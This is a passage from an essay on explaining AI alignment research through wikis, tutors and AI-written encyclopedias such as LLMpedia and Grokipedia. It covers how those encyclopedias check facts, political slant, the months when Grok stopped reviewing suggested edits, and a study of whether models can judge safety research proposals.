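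People already in the field find most new ideas in papers and posts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* maps a year's research for newcomers and for researchers trying to find something they vaguely remember reading. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment researchers connected to LessWrong) and a year of Twitter. They organized about 800 links but spent only about two hours on each entry.

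This was the review's third annual edition. Starting a new edition each year is a sensible way to avoid some upkeep, since readers can see how old the review is and nobody has to keep last year's entries current. But readers still have to learn each idea from the original paper or post, because the review only lists where to find it and summarizes what critics have said about it.

AI assistants are probably now also a common way to learn alignment. Somebody who asks one to explain a paper may never visit a wiki or enrol in a course, so none of these figures would include them. Surveying researchers and newcomers about where they learned a few specific ideas would be more useful than comparing website traffic.

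### How alignment differs from mathematics and philosophy

Alignment research changes faster than most of the material on nLab or in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A proof in the Stacks Project stays valid when new AI models come out, and a philosopher can usually leave an encyclopedia entry unrevised for four years. The team behind the Atlas feared that they could not keep it current by hand.

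The alignment literature is also less formal than that of mathematics or philosophy. An influential argument may exist only as a forum post, with an important correction 40 comments below it. Someone who wants to explain the argument has to read the discussion and judge whether the correction is right. Mathematicians and philosophers also post drafts and argue online, but they usually end up with a refereed article or a book to cite.

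Few people are qualified to make that judgement, and most are busy with research. AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* listed the kinds of help the team wanted, roughly in order of priority, starting with advice from experts on their own subjects. Subject editors at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do this checking as a normal part of academic life, but an alignment researcher at a company or a small nonprofit may have no comparable reason to review somebody else's page.

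Outside money partly makes up for this. Some funders have paid several people to explain alignment full-time, and philosophers and mathematicians rarely have such funders. But the grants to these alignment projects covered between three months and about a year, and a few funders provided most of the money. AISafety.info's fundraising appeal suggests that readers will not replace those funders. The philosophers' encyclopedia, by contrast, can draw on its endowment.

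Companies also hold much of the knowledge. The Atlas aimed to explain the research programmes of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in depth, but outsiders can explain only what a company has published. Unlike a mathematician, who can try to prove a doubtful lemma on nLab, a reader who doubts a claim about how a company trained its model may have no way to check it. An employee who knows the answer may not be allowed to correct the page.

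## What changes when AI writes the explanations

The alignment projects spent most of their money paying people to write pages, which AI now does very cheaply. AISafety.info published about 300 answers on roughly $100,000. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok, opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by the following August, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026). AI has also made it cheap to adapt an explanation to one reader. It has helped less with checking explanations, and somebody still has to take responsibility for revising pages, settling disputes and earning readers' trust.

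### Fluent drafts

AI drafts usually read well, which makes their faults harder to see. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only pre-2026 literature. Experts then compared AI proposals with papers researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

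Neither test involved explanations, but both suggest that an expert would still have to read each draft. Suppose a page takes ten hours to write by hand, while an expert needs two hours to check and fix an AI draft. A team with 2,000 hours a year could then publish 1,000 pages in its first year instead of 200. But if each page needs an hour of checking every six months, upkeep would take all 2,000 hours from the second year on.

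### A tutor for each reader

Arbital's software used a reader's answer to one opening question to choose a path of prerequisite pages, whereas an AI tutor can keep asking questions. Suppose the nurse from Arbital's Bayes example says that a patient with a positive test is 90 percent likely to be ill. The tutor can tell from this answer that the nurse has ignored how few patients are ill to begin with. It can then go back to counting 100 patients, without an author having had to predict the mistake or link the right page to it.

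An AI tutor could greatly reduce the number of readers lost on long paths. If 90 percent of readers understand each of ten steps, about 35 percent understand all ten. If a tutor notices every failure and explains the step again, and the second explanation also works 90 percent of the time, 99 percent get through each step and about 90 percent get through all ten. The tutor will probably miss some failures, since people often think they have understood something when they have not. Still, a tutor explains things to one person at a time, as Qiaochu Yuan preferred to do.

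Trials with older models had mixed results. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) tested a tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor as from a class on the same material, and in less time. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

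In both trials, people had prepared material for the successful tutor. The Harvard team wrote step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions, and teachers supplied hints for the Turkish one. Current models need less of this help on standard topics, but a tutor explaining a disputed topic in alignment may have only a forum post and 40 comments to work from. A good shared page would give it better source material.

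A shared page also lets people correct one another. If an AI tutor misexplains reward-seeking to 500 people in private conversations, an expert who would have spotted the error never sees it. On a shared page, a single correction helps everyone who reads it later. Researchers can also cite the page knowing that others will read the same words, whereas two students with different tutors may learn different meanings of the same term. Tutors therefore remove most of the need for Arbital's path software, but less of the need for its pages.

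### How LLMpedia's pages are made and checked

LLMpedia is a research project that publishes its prompts, its articles and the results of its checks. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write about 1.3 million articles from memory, without looking anything up. About a million came from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now far behind the best ones. The process started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and repeated these steps:

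1. The model proposes six or seven headings for the subject, writes the article, and marks terms that might deserve articles of their own.
2. Software merges different spellings of the same term.
3. The model removes terms that are too general, such as "engineer".
4. Software looks for terms with similar meanings, and a model decides whether they are duplicates.
5. The remaining terms join a queue, and the model writes about each in turn.

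This produces an encyclopedia that follows the model's own associations. None of the steps considers what a reader needs to know first.

Saeed and Razniewski checked a sample of articles on 2,010 subjects. Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten factual claims from each article. Software then searched Wikipedia or a list of 133 approved web domains for evidence, using only the subject's name so that the article could not affect the search. GPT-4.1-nano marked each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini's articles, as reported in *LLMPEDIA* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski's guide to the public site.

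| Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the first article | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links away | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links away | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The few refuted claims make the articles look very accurate. Saeed and Razniewski also calculate

precision = supported / (supported + refuted)

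which comes to 97.1 percent for the random sample. But this leaves out nearly a third of the claims, and nobody knows how many of those are true. The problem is worst for obscure subjects, where a reader is also least likely to find another source.

LLMpedia's *nLab* article contains an error that this kind of check could easily miss. GPT-5-mini correctly gives the launch date as 2008, but writes that the site emerged from discussions on forums such as MathOverflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange. Those forums opened in 2009 and 2010, and nLab grew out of a blog. A checker needs the forums' launch dates to refute the claim, but a search for "nLab" might not find them, in which case the claim would count as unverifiable. GPT-5-mini was writing from memory, and a current model with web access would probably get this right.

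AI-written explanations can also be out of date. In LLMpedia's *Citizendium* article, DeepSeek V3.2 writes that the project operates under a formal charter, but its members voted to abolish the charter in 2016. A model trained on a lot of text about a site's early years and little about its decline may easily present outdated information as current.

Using one model to check another saves a lot of work, but the checker makes mistakes too. Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator check 99 of GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts, 33 of each kind. The annotator judged only 24 claims refuted, compared with the model's 33. The audit also covers less than 0.2 percent of the subjects. At ten minutes each, checking all of GPT-5-mini's million articles by hand would take about 168,000 hours, or 84 years of full-time work.

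Saeed and Razniewski describe LLMpedia as a research tool, not a reference encyclopedia, and warn that an article with accurate claims can still be incomplete or badly organized. These flaws matter even more in explanations. A beginner will get lost in a derivation if the third step comes before the second, even if every sentence is true.

### Grokipedia's sources and slant

Grokipedia was built to compete with Wikipedia, but *What did Elon change?* (2025) concluded that it drew heavily on Wikipedia when it launched. Its articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had many more citations, but the quality of the sources varied widely. A few articles cited conversations with Grok itself.

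Grokipedia's articles have fewer citations for their length than Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) includes a later comparison of articles from September 2026 on 200 core topics. Wikipedia averaged 24.0 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia averaged 20.5. In 88 percent of the article pairs, academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's.

The journalist Bill Adair read Grokipedia's articles about himself and other subjects. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), he reported its mistakes but thought Wikipedia could learn from its ability to find obscure details. Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia with their own AI encyclopedia, LLMpedia, on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited subjects and found LLMpedia more factual. None of these studies shows how often Grokipedia gets a technical explanation wrong.

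Political biographies give some idea of how AI handles disputed subjects. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about 1,614 Republican and Democratic politicians. The Grokipedia article seemed to have a more conservative author for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half the Democrats. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians were further left than Wikipedia's, and its biographies of the most conservative politicians were further right.

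If the same happened with AI-written pages about research positions, a page on Cotra's view of AI takeover and one on Turner's view of reward would each favour the view it describes more than a human editor's version would. Readers might find both pages persuasive but have a poor idea of how much the positions overlap.

Checking facts would not catch a slant in an AI-written article. Saeed and Razniewski told models to write about the same subjects in the role of a left-leaning, neutral or conservative editor. In the article on Malay people, the left-leaning version used 13 words from a list of typically left-leaning vocabulary, while the neutral one used two. All three versions asserted the same basic facts. Across the experiment, the instructions changed the emphasis but hardly changed the precision. AI can therefore easily write a version for every side of a dispute, but people still need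 some way to decide whether each version is fair.

### When Grok stopped reviewing edits

People cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but they can select a passage and suggest a change, and Grok decides whether to make it. In the first few months, Grok took a median of about three minutes to decide. Citizendium's editors took three days to fix an urgent error in one formula, so an AI reviewer can be much faster than a human one.

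Decisions on suggested edits stopped around 24 April 2026, and xAI did not announce it. DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. As a test, they suggested adding an easily verified fact, SpaceX's June stock market launch, to the company's article, and got no decision. They then examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit. These pages had 225,496 suggestions in total, of which 13,002 were still waiting, and none had been decided in the previous three months. Archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April showed no changes to the text either.

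Factual corrections made up 97 percent of the suggestions, and Grok had previously accepted about three quarters of them, so spam does not explain the halt. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

Grokipedia's public edit log was also unreliable. On 14 March xAI apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia, which broke the links between old suggestions and the passages they referred to. The log then listed many accepted suggestions as rejected. For example, nine of ten accepted edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appeared as rejected, even though the text seemed to include them. Wikipedia's page histories let readers see what changed and when, but Grokipedia's log could lead them to think that accepted edits had been rejected.

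Grok had resumed checking articles and processing suggestions by the end of September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report. The following day, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a redesign that included a new page for following edits, in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). The halt had lasted about five months, and many people would not want to wait that long for a correction to their own biography.

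Like nLab and the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, Grokipedia came to depend on a few devoted volunteers. Thirteen people made nearly 40,000 suggestions, 42.6 percent of all those from humans. One of them submitted more than 8,000 corrections. When Grok stopped responding, these volunteers could not make the changes themselves or appoint another reviewer. On PlanetMath, by contrast, a member could take over an entry if its owner ignored corrections. AI can do most of the revising, but if the company switches it off, every page starts to go out of date at the same time.

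### Whether AI can judge research

The editors of an alignment reference also have to judge research, for instance when deciding which arguments deserve a page. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a related task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

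The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and a model had to pick the higher-scored one. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77 percent, while guessing would get 50. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. The other models scored as low as 41 percent, and none did clearly better than guessing.

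The human figure depends heavily on discussion and on selecting the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues report that before either step, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* at LessWrong objected that the models had no chance to discuss their answers. A co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

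Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

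In TASTE, researchers judged plans for future work, and nobody yet knows which plans would succeed. The paper therefore does not show whether AI can tell a clear explanation from a confusing one. A site can measure an explanation's quality more directly by giving readers a problem to solve afterwards.

TASTE is more relevant to decisions that no such measurement can settle, such as whether an objection to Cotra's argument is strong enough to include. Current models are probably poor judges of this, but given the 53 percent figure, a single expert may not be much better. Having two experts discuss the objection before deciding would be safer than relying on a model or one expert alone.

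### Question sites and Wikipedia

When people ask an AI instead of a website, nobody else can find the answer. This has hurt question sites in particular. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site, fell by about 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to mathematics forums and to Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics, which may have protected the mathematics forums. Models are now very good at it, so that protection has probably gone.

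When the easy questions disappear, a site loses traffic and a way for newcomers to practise. Those questions also gave people like Yuan a topic, a reader and quick thanks. The remaining questions may interest experts more, but fewer people can answer them.

Wikipedia has lost readers as well. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8 percent fewer pages than a year earlier, and partly blamed search engines that answer questions directly with AI. Wikipedia is large enough that this loss will not endanger it, but a specialist site with 20 expert readers a month is more vulnerable, because each one who switches to a chatbot is one fewer person to notice mistakes.

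AI text has also given Wikipedia's volunteers more to check. In August 2025, the English edition began letting administrators delete pages without the usual discussion if they showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references to works that don't exist. In August 2026, DiResta and Robertson wrote that Wikipedia "blocks AI submissions". Blocking them is a reasonable defence for a site that relies on unpaid checkers, since an article generated in a minute can take a volunteer an hour to verify. But Wikipedia also loses drafts that an expert could have turned into good pages.

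AI systems still rely heavily on what those volunteers write. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis in which the marketing software company Ahrefs found about 25 million citations of Wikipedia in AI answers and about 356,000 of Grokipedia.
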